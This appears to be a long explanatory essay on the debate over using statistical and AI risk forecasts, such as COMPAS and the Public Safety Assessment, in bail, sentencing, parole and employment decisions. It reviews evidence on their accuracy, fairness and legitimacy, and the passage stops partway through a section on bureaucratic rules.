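# Should AI Systems Be Permitted to Forecast Individual Conduct for Decisions That Control People?

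## How forecasts of individual conduct are made and used

A forecast of individual conduct is a statistical or AI model's estimate of how likely a named person is to do something in a given period, such as commit another crime within two years or resign by the summer. Courts, police forces and employers act on such forecasts, often against the wishes of the person concerned. Criminal courts have the longest and best documented experience with them, so much of what is known about the practice comes from those courts.

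In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence for which the judge had considered forecasts of reoffending. Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a presentence report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product that rates a person's risk from a criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison, but the prosecutor asked the judge to weigh them anyway. The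 judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis appealed and lost. The justices held that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence and had said that it would have been the same without the scores.

Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed COMPAS in 1998 for purposes other than sentencing. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes 41 scales, most of them about matters like housing, money and drug use, which help officers place, supervise and plan treatment for people already in the system. A risk score is a rank from 1 to 10. Someone who scores 4 looks less risky than 60% of a comparison group and riskier than 30% of it. Scores of 8 to 10 count as high. The agency that buys the software picks the comparison group, so the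 same answers could produce a different score at another agency. Northpointe compares the method to the way insurers price the risk of car accidents. The comparison is fair, because the score the judge saw was an observation about people with records like Loomis's, applied to Loomis.

### Control decisions and offers of help

If the judge had followed the warning, the same three high scores might have moved Loomis up the list for a treatment program. That would have been an offer of help, which the person may refuse, rather than a control decision, which restricts, watches, penalizes or excludes the person whose conduct is forecast. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight prominent systems, some used for control and others for help. Colleges use one, Navigate, to find students likely to drop out and offer them support. Lenders use another, Upstart,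 to decide who gets a loan and at what rate.

In criminal justice, the same instrument can be used both to help people and to control them. The psychologists Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006), in *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, hold that treatment should go to higher-risk cases, which makes a high score a reason to give someone more help. Andrews and Bonta also wrote the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. The uses they list for it, as quoted by the U.S. Courts, include finding treatment targets and setting a prisoner's security level. Treatment can also be a form of control, as when a probationer must attend a drug program under threat of prison. Whether a decision controls someone depends on what follows from the score and whether the person can refuse.

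### How an instrument is built

An actuarial instrument is a fixed scoring rule, built from past cases, that turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its makers publish the formula. Judges in many American jurisdictions consult it when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what conditions.

The designers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) began by choosing which outcomes to forecast. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists three: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The data did not determine this choice. The designers could instead have forecast whether the accused would threaten a witness, or whether the accused would lose a job because of a month in jail. Choosing the outcomes requires a value judgment about which harms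 count.

Designers next need a recorded stand-in for the outcome. No file lists every crime that a person commits, so the PSA counts arrests, including arrests by citation or summons. Wang and colleagues call the gap between what a decision maker cares about and what the data record a target-construct mismatch. Their clearest example is Optum's ImpactPro, a tool for finding patients with high medical needs. It forecast health costs, which are a poor guide to need among people who struggle to get care. An employer who wants to forecast misconduct has the same problem, because the usual record is a sustained complaint, which exists only if somebody complained and an investigator agreed. Designers can study how wide such a gap is, but they have to judge how wide a gap is tolerable when someone may lose their liberty or job as a result.

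Then the designers fit weights to past cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that the PSA's designers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half. The rest had incomplete records or involved people the courts had detained, and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing. This problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some people, is called selective labels. From the usable cases the researchers kept nine facts: age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of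 an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up.

Fitting a forecasting model is mostly arithmetic, but choosing which facts it may use takes judgment. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) excludes race, ethnicity and geography. Whether to include sex is a harder decision, because either choice treats some people worse than the other would. Loomis objected that COMPAS took gender into account, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, cites evidence that an instrument that ignores sex can overstate the risk that women pose.

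A score becomes a forecast that someone can act on only once there is a threshold. The PSA converts its points into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call where to draw such a line "a normative rather than an empirical matter". The choice depends on how much weight each kind of mistake should carry, which data cannot settle. Suppose a judge considers releasing someone who goes on to offend four times as harmful as jailing someone who would have kept out of trouble. Detention then makes sense above a 20% risk, because at 20% the expected harm of release (0.2 × 4) equals that of detention (0.8 × 1). If the judge considers the two harms equal, the threshold rises to 50%.

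Finally, someone decides what action follows from the forecast. Each place that adopts the PSA must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so two neighboring counties can treat the same score differently. Loomis's case had no such rule. The presentence report described what the scores were for, and the judge also used them for another purpose.

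### From parole tables to machine learning

The method dates from 1927, when the chairman of the Illinois parole board asked a group of professors to study its work. One of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, went through the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reprints the list of facts that Burgess considered. Some are familiar, such as previous record and age at parole, but others are dated, such as the nationality of the man's father and whether the man was a "hobo", a "gangster" or a "ne'er-do-well".

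Burgess gave a man one point for each of 21 facts on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole; of those with 2 to 4 points, 76% did. But few men had such extreme scores. Of the 1,000 men in the table, which Schuessler (1955) reprints in *Parole Prediction*, 68 were in the best group and 25 in the worst. The largest group, 287 men with 7 to 9 points, violated at a rate of 44%, so the board's predictions for them would have been little better than chance.

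Illinois began using the system in 1932 and 1933 and hired sociologists and actuaries to write a forecast, called a "prognasio", for each prisoner up for parole. From the start, Burgess thought the rates would help the board decide on release and help parole officers spend less time on men who would manage alone and more on "those in need of assistance". Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the early instruments to the belief that crime comes mostly from an inferior class of people, tainted from birth, whom the state should separate from the reformable and confine. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his factors included "mental age". But Stevenson and Cox allow that the influence of eugenics on early risk tools shows mainly in indirect ways, and that tainted origins don't condemn the tools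 in use now.

The tables also became outdated quickly. A sociologist who followed 1,108 men paroled in Illinois in 1939 and 1940 found that their rate of parole violation was, on average, about 13 percentage points lower than the state's 1938 table forecast. Every later instrument has the same weakness, because its weights come from people who lived under earlier conditions.

For decades Illinois was nearly alone in using statistical forecasts for parole decisions. The approach spread in the 1970s, when the federal parole authorities adopted the Salient Factor Score, which had seven items, most of them about past offenses. The Level of Service Inventory is broader. Its revised version, from the 1990s, has 54 questions in ten areas, including companions, leisure, money and attitudes, because it was meant to measure things about a person that could change. COMPAS is similarly broad. The PSA,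 which appeared in 2013, returned to using a few facts from court records.

Modern AI plays a smaller role in forecasting individual conduct than the public debate suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk instruments now used in criminal justice still appear to rest on old actuarial techniques. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs the program combines) at the Pennsylvania parole board. They mention language models only as one of the techniques that the term "machine learning" covers.

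One review suggests that complex models have a limited advantage in court decisions because they gain most from rich data such as text, audio and video, while a court's file on a defendant holds only a few facts about age, record and work. In simulations, newer methods have beaten older ones only some of the time. The review was not exhaustive and covered only pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. If its explanation is right, complex models could have a larger advantage for employers, who hold years of their employees' messages.

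### What the measures mean

A forecasting tool can seem much better by one measure than by another. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculated how the COMPAS "high risk" flag for violence performed on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. The results below are scaled down to 100 people and rounded.

| | Arrested for violence | Not arrested for violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
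| Flagged high risk | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate, or how common the forecast conduct is in the population being scored, is 17%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to engage in that conduct, here 7 of 15, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would not engage in it, here 8 of 83, or about 10%.

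People often confuse the last two measures. Eight people were flagged but not arrested for violence. They made up 53% of everyone flagged and 10% of everyone not arrested for violence, so a vendor can accurately quote the 10% and a defense lawyer the 53%. The long dispute over whether COMPAS is fair to Black defendants is largely about which of these measures should be equal across races.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is the least helpful measure here. The flag was correct for 82 people in 100, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been correct for 83.

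The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a model flags people who will do the thing than people who will not. COMPAS flagged 7 of the 17 who were arrested for violence, about 40%, and 9.2% of the others before rounding, which gives a ratio of 4.3. This number measures the strength of the signal, and with the base rate it fixes the PPV:

PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / likelihood ratio))

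Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds that a person in Broward County will be arrested for violence are 17 to 83. The flag multiplies those odds by 4.3, raising them to about 7 to 8, as the top row of the table shows. If the same instrument were used where only 3% of people are arrested for violence while awaiting trial, a figure Pollanen describes as typical, the odds would start at 3 to 97, and 12% of the people it flagged would be arrested for violence.

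AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who engaged in the forecast conduct than to one who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because it doesn't require a threshold. One systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, while how often a flag is correct also depends on how common the conduct is. Pollanen estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, a flag might be correct about 70% of the time if half the people engage in the conduct, but about 10% of the time if 3% do.

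Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk do what was forecast. Calibration matters to anyone who takes the number at face value, but few validation studies report it. Forecasts can also be calibrated and useless. Giving every person in Broward County a risk of 17%, the overall rate there, would be perfectly calibrated, but the AUC would be 0.5, meaning the forecasts would not separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Forecasts calibrated in one place may also be miscalibrated in another. Wang and colleagues note that some places using the PSA have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind it, so a threshold set on those data leads courts to detain too many people. A COMPAS score is a rank, and it can be read as a probability only after someone looks up how often people with that rank were arrested.

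### Three positions

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what to allow, and they fall into roughly three camps. One would permit forecasts of individual conduct for control decisions, since judges and managers forecast anyway and a written rule can at least be tested. Another would permit a forecast only when whoever deploys it has justified it. Wang and colleagues, who hold that such systems are illegitimate by default, are in this camp. The third would forbid the practice. The camps disagree partly over facts, namely how accurately anyone can forecast one person's conduct, and whether arrests and complaints record what people did or whom the authorities were watching. It is also unclear whether officials who see forecasts decide any better than those who don't, and Loomis's judge said the scores had made no difference to the sentence. Some opponents would object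 even to a perfect forecast, because they believe the state may confine people only for what they have already done.

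## The case for permitting forecasts

People who would permit these forecasts point out that officials and managers already make them. A judge setting bail guesses whether the defendant will return to court, and a manager who passes over an employee for a long project may be guessing that the employee will soon leave. Hardly anyone writes these guesses down or checks them later. Banning models would not stop this guessing, so supporters would rather have forecasts that are stated and that others can test.

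Research on judges gives some support to the case for permitting forecasts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed criminal history, work and local ties but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best matched the decisions of three quarters of the participants. This suggests that judges' own accounts of how they decide are unreliable. It doesn't by itself show that they forecast badly, because simple rules of thumb can be accurate. In asylum courts that assign cases at random, some judges also decide very differently from others, so the result depends partly on who hears the case.

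### Clinical and statistical prediction

The classic evidence for this position comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgments about people with forecasts that a fixed procedure made from the same information. Meehl concluded that when there are only a few possible outcomes, such as violating parole or not, a fixed procedure based on statistics would never be less accurate than a clinician. For open-ended questions, Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable.

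The earliest study Meehl found was Burgess's work on Illinois parole. Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) describes how Burgess compared a point-based rule with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the first psychiatrist expected to succeed on parole, 85% did, but only 30% of those he expected to fail did fail. The second psychiatrist was right about 80% of the expected successes and 51% of the expected failures. Burgess's rule, which forecast success for anyone with at least ten points, was right about 86% of its expected successes and 51% of its expected failures. It therefore roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast. It also had the harder task, because the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the rule had to classify everyone.

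*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. According to Recht's summary, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In some of the paper's analyses, the share in which it was clearly better falls to 33%. A second review, of 48 comparisons, favored statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%. Both reviews found many ties, but formulas were often better than experts and seldom worse. That may be reason enough for an agency with thousands of cases to use a formula, which is also cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

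Experts who forecast a person's conduct from experience are also reasoning from groups, usually smaller ones that they remember imperfectly. The old objection that statistics about a group reveal nothing about a particular member therefore applies to them too. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection in 1942, writing that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because he either will or won't. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint from doctors by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either.

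Recht accepts Meehl's result but thinks that the way researchers keep score almost guarantees it. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with identical files go on to reoffend. A forecaster who has only the file gives each of them a risk p. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. For this group it is

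0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

If 30% of a group will do what is being forecast, the forecast for everyone that gives the lowest average squared error is 0.3, with an error of 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 would give 0.25. In any group, the group's own rate gives the lowest error, so the best forecast from a file is the rate among people with that file, which an actuarial table estimates from past cases. A clinician with the same information can match a good table but not beat it, and one who gives different numbers to people with identical files will usually do worse.

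An expert can therefore forecast better than the table only by knowing something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg, so anyone who knows about the leg will forecast better than the table. Meehl allowed for such exceptions but wanted to count how often the experts were right to make them, and to ignore the experts if the table did better. Recht calls this a rigged game. Officials may weigh benefits that no score captures, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. This is a serious objection to letting a forecast settle a decision, but it gives no reason to think that the official's own forecast is more accurate.

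### The New York bail study

Meehl's comparison requires knowing how each forecast turned out. Courts usually don't know this, because they can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. If a judge jailed someone whom a model would have released, nobody can observe whether the judge or the model was right.

The simplest repair is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, but this can mislead because judges also see things that aren't in the data. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, and the judge jails the one with a gang tattoo. If the tattoo indicates danger, the released man's good behavior makes the jailed man look safer than he is, and makes a model that would release both men look better than it should.

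Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a better way around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail cases from New York City. They chose bail partly because judges there may legally consider only how the defendant is likely to behave before trial. In sentencing, a judge may also consider punishment or deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may reflect those aims instead. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem.

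New York's courts assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar mixes of defendants, even in traits missing from the case files. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80 released. Because all 90 actually went free, their outcomes are on record, and the researchers can check whether the model's 80 or the strict judge's 80 caused less trouble.

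This doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges' private information mattered.

Their model used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the simulation, the court released defendants in order of the risk the model predicted, starting with the lowest. If the court jailed as many people as the judges had, crime, measured mainly by failure to appear in court, would fall by up to 24.7%. If it instead held crime at its existing level, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. A court couldn't achieve both reductions in full at once. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the gains came with smaller racial disparities and held up when the researchers allowed for the possibility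 that judges were more lenient toward defendants with jobs or spouses.

Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous.

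The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' conduct. Following that model would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model had no information about crime that the judges lacked, so its advantage was probably consistency. This may be the best evidence that unstated forecasts are worse than stated ones, because it compares the judges' habits written down as a rule with the same habits applied case by case.

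The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. This is a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest, because whether replacing all of their decisions was an improvement depended on how one weighs jailing people against letting some offend.

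Both studies simulate a court that follows the model. Real judges often don't, so the studies don't measure the effects of actual deployments. Researchers have studied forecasts of misconduct among Chicago police officers, but employers would struggle to repeat the test because few companies assign staff at random to lenient and strict managers, and no law limits a manager's reasons for dismissing someone to a single forecast.

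### Untrained people against COMPAS

In the same year as the bail study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a result that seemed to undermine the case for permitting forecasts. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, giving sex, age, current charge and number of prior adult and juvenile offenses. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling their answers raised accuracy to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*.

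COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information about each defendant. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy using only age and the number of earlier convictions. This finding weakens the case for COMPAS more than the case for stated forecasts, because a rule with two facts is easier to publish and check than a commercial product.

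The study's design also helped the participants. After each guess they learned whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants had been rearrested, so a tendency to predict rearrest did little harm to their accuracy. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people. They told only some participants whether their guesses were right, and added a version about arrests for violence, which were much rarer (11% in this sample, lower than in Pollanen's). The table shows how often each forecast was right.

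| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Arrest for violence (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People who got feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People who got no feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Forecasting that nobody will be arrested | 52% | 89% |

People who received no feedback forecast violence badly because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. But COMPAS did only as well as a forecast that nobody would be arrested.

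Ranking gives a more useful comparison. Lin and colleagues also used records of people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison, and gave participants ten more facts about each person from the Level of Service Inventory. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with about 50% for a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the inventory's own score and 80% when ranked by the researchers' statistical model. In a second set of records, where 29% were rearrested, the gap was smaller, with 57% for participants, 62% for the inventory and 66% for the model. When people and tools had only a few basic facts, they ranked defendants about equally well. The extra information helped the model, but people made little use of it.

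Judges work from long files and may never learn what happened to the people they released, which makes forecasting harder. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges record their risk estimates and later tell them the outcomes. This would probably correct a tendency to overestimate, though they expect it would be harder to improve how judges rank people by risk. The records would also give others explicit forecasts to test, without the need for a model.

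By 2026 it was still unsettled whether people or models forecast better, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results as mixed both in the laboratory and in the courts. In experiments, people sometimes match the algorithm and sometimes do worse. The experiments may overstate how well people forecast, because participants see only a few relevant facts, while a judge must also weigh police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner.

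The evidence from courts is also mixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges' unaided decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), where the options were release on a signature, small cash bail or large cash bail. The PSA's recommendations were wrong more often and had a higher false positive rate for new offenses, so following them would have imposed cash bail on more people unnecessarily. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, while the New York model was far more complex and learned from local cases. The New York result therefore supports only that model in that city.

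### Auditing a model and auditing a mind

Supporters would have another argument for a model even if it were no more accurate than a judge. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can run a model on thousands of old files and compare its errors for Black and white defendants, or change one fact in a file and see whether the score changes. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with only the defendant's race changed, and asking the judge may not help, since people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, as the bail judges were about the factors they weighed.

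The argument depends on the auditor having access. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, in an account of the four researchers' work, says that keeping the necessary data is expensive and that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work, so governments may have to require it. COMPAS, for example, uses a secret formula, and Loomis argued without success that using it in sentencing violated due process.

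Outsiders can learn a good deal about a secret model if they can get its scores and the outcomes. ProPublica did this in 2016 with the Broward County records, and its work started the long dispute over racial bias in COMPAS. But those were public records about people in the court system. An employer usually holds the model, the scores and the personnel files, and if it refuses an audit, its employees can check the model no better than they could check a manager's hunch.

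Access isn't always enough for an audit, because selective labels also limit what auditors can measure. To learn whether a bail model treats Black and white defendants of equal risk alike, an auditor needs to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If an employer dismisses everyone its model flags for likely misconduct, there will be no record of how many would have followed the rules, so even an auditor with every file couldn't calculate the false positive rate.

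## The case for making deployers justify each forecast

When nobody can calculate how often an employer's model is wrong, critics can't prove that it does harm, and it usually stays in use. People in the middle camp would reverse the burden of proof. They hold that forecasting people's futures to make decisions about them is illegitimate by default, and that whoever deploys such a system must show that it avoids a set of known flaws. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, is the main statement of this view.

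"Predictive optimization" is their name for systems that meet three conditions: machine learning produces the decision rule, the rule forecasts a future outcome, and someone uses the forecast to make a decision about that person. In their example, a college uses a model to forecast each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest forecasts. Admitting everyone above a certain test score wouldn't qualify, because it uses no machine learning. A model that copies admissions officers' past choices wouldn't qualify either, because it doesn't forecast anything about an applicant's future, nor would a model that ranks high schools, because it doesn't make decisions about individuals. The boundary is fuzzy because some models are as simple as a handwritten rule.

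To find real cases, the researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times* and descriptions of modeling contests with large prizes. They found 47 candidates and closely studied eight that were still in use, affected many people in serious ways and had enough public documentation to examine.

### Seven flaws

Wang and colleagues argue that seven flaws recur in these systems and that better engineering can't easily remove them. One is that a good forecast may not lead to a good decision. A court that can forecast who will miss a hearing may jail those people or set high bail. Reminding defendants of their court dates also reduces missed hearings, but the court can't learn that from the forecast.

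Another problem is the mismatch between what officials care about and what their records show. For example, a Pennsylvania county uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Much maltreatment never comes to light, so the tool forecasts whether a child will enter foster care or be reported repeatedly within two years. Both outcomes depend on neighbors and caseworkers as well as on parents.

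Models also lose accuracy when the people they score differ from the people in the training data. The developers of the Ohio Risk Assessment System built and tested it on a small sample of Ohio defendants, but courts around the country now use it. Even with suitable data, accuracy is limited because people commit some crimes on impulse. Developers also often overstate accuracy. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that warns hospitals of sepsis, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured 0.63.

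The errors are also unevenly distributed across groups. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect score can't give them both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so designers have to choose which kind of equality to satisfy. ProPublica found that the false positive rate of COMPAS was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

People need a way to challenge wrong decisions, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation saves. In 2013 the Netherlands deployed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led officials to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that the parents had no effective way to correct. The scandal eventually brought down the government.

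The last flaw is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether defendants agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". A defendant can guess which answer is safer, and the company behind COMPAS acknowledges that some people may fake their answers.

Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems for all seven flaws and found some evidence of every flaw in every system. They graded the evidence as concrete in 22 of the 56 combinations and as partial or circumstantial in the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, the two systems that outsiders have studied most, account for 12 of the 22. They blame the gaps in evidence on secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible. But they drew the flaws from past controversies and picked the systems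 for their impact, so the results are stronger evidence about prominent systems than about forecasting systems in general.

### What a deployer would have to show

The authors turned the seven flaws into a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, that developers and decision makers should answer before they deploy a system. Those who can't answer satisfactorily shouldn't be allowed to deploy it. Campaigners can put the same questions to an agency that is about to buy a system, and developers can use them to check their own work, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a short summary of the research. For example, an employer that wanted to dismiss staff because a model flagged them for likely theft would have to explain why recorded complaints are a good stand-in for theft and how an employee could correct a mistake in the file. The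 proposal doesn't settle who would judge the answers, which is partly a legal question.

Wang and colleagues want a system to deliver at least the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. A deployer must show more when it is a government rather than a company, when the consequences are severe, when the decision penalizes people rather than giving them opportunities, and when people have no alternative. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions. Hiring requires less justification because a rejected applicant can try another company. Dismissal seems to me closer to detention than to hiring in one respect, since the employee loses something they already have.

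For some uses, no existing tool may be able to meet the burden. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, requiring deployers to justify forecasts used for pretrial detention would have much the same effect as banning those forecasts, at least for now.

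### Forecasting failure and finding what helps

A deployer could show that a forecast is accurate and still have chosen the wrong thing to estimate. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the main ethical problem with risk assessment is its purpose. A judge can use a forecast based on age and old convictions to decide whom not to release, but it offers little guidance on how to make anyone less likely to reoffend. The paper proposes using data to find the causes of crime and reduce them.

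Prisons and probation services have partly moved in this direction through the risk-need-responsivity model, which most risk assessments now follow. It calls for more intensive services for higher-risk people (risk), treatment aimed at changeable factors linked to offending, such as drug use or unemployment (need), and methods suited to the person's abilities and mental health (responsivity). Barabas and colleagues note that many of the changeable factors predict reoffending less well than criminal history does. Designers added them anyway because, unlike past convictions, they are things a probation officer can help change.

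But developers still choose these factors by regression, which finds those that correlate with reoffending whether or not they cause it. Suppose heavy drinking makes people lose their jobs and also gets them arrested. Unemployment will then predict arrest, but finding these people work may do little to prevent it.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the difference formally. Let Y be 1 if a defendant misses a hearing and 0 if not. Y(0) is what would happen without help, Y(1) is what would happen with it, and X stands for the recorded facts about the person. A court that targets risk helps people for whom

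E[Y(0) | X] > t

where E[… | X] means the average among people with those facts and t is a threshold. A court that targets benefit helps people for whom

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Ordinary risk scores estimate only the first quantity. Suppose a court has 300 defendants in three equal groups and can afford caseworker help for only 100 of them.

| Group of 100 | Would miss a hearing without help | Would miss a hearing with help | Missed hearings prevented |
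|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Middle risk | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Lowest risk | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Perhaps many people in the highest-risk group have left the state, while those in the middle forget their dates or can't get time off work. Helping the highest-risk group would then prevent two missed hearings, while helping the middle group would prevent 18. Helping 100 people chosen at random would prevent about eight on average, so choosing the people with the highest risk scores would do worse here than choosing at random, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

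Programs vary in how well forecast risk predicts who will benefit from an intervention. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model forecast that they would stay on benefits for a long time. The forecasts were more accurate than earlier ones, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Cook County, Illinois, used the Public Safety Assessment to recommend electronic monitoring. Monitoring was estimated to reduce missed hearings somewhat more for riskier defendants, so risk was a rough guide to benefit. At the same level of risk, however, monitoring appeared to help white defendants more than Black or Hispanic ones.

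Sometimes a forecast is enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because umbrellas work for everyone and don't affect the weather. Detention is a little like this if the court only cares whether a person will leave town and miss a hearing, since jail prevents that. If the court also cares about what happens later, a forecast isn't enough, because there is evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, makes people more likely to reoffend in the long run.

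Estimating benefit is also harder than estimating risk. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so researchers need a randomized trial or strong assumptions about why some people got help and others didn't. An agency may also have moral reasons to help those in the worst position even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this, but want agencies to state and defend such reasons openly.

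### The argument from bureaucracy

Supporters of forecasting often answer demands for explanation by pointing out that human minds are opaque too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They argue that a model should be compared with an organization's rules, because institutions seldom leave decisions about loans, jobs or college places to one person's judgment. Institutions use formal rules and procedures instead, partly because individuals are biased and inconsistent.

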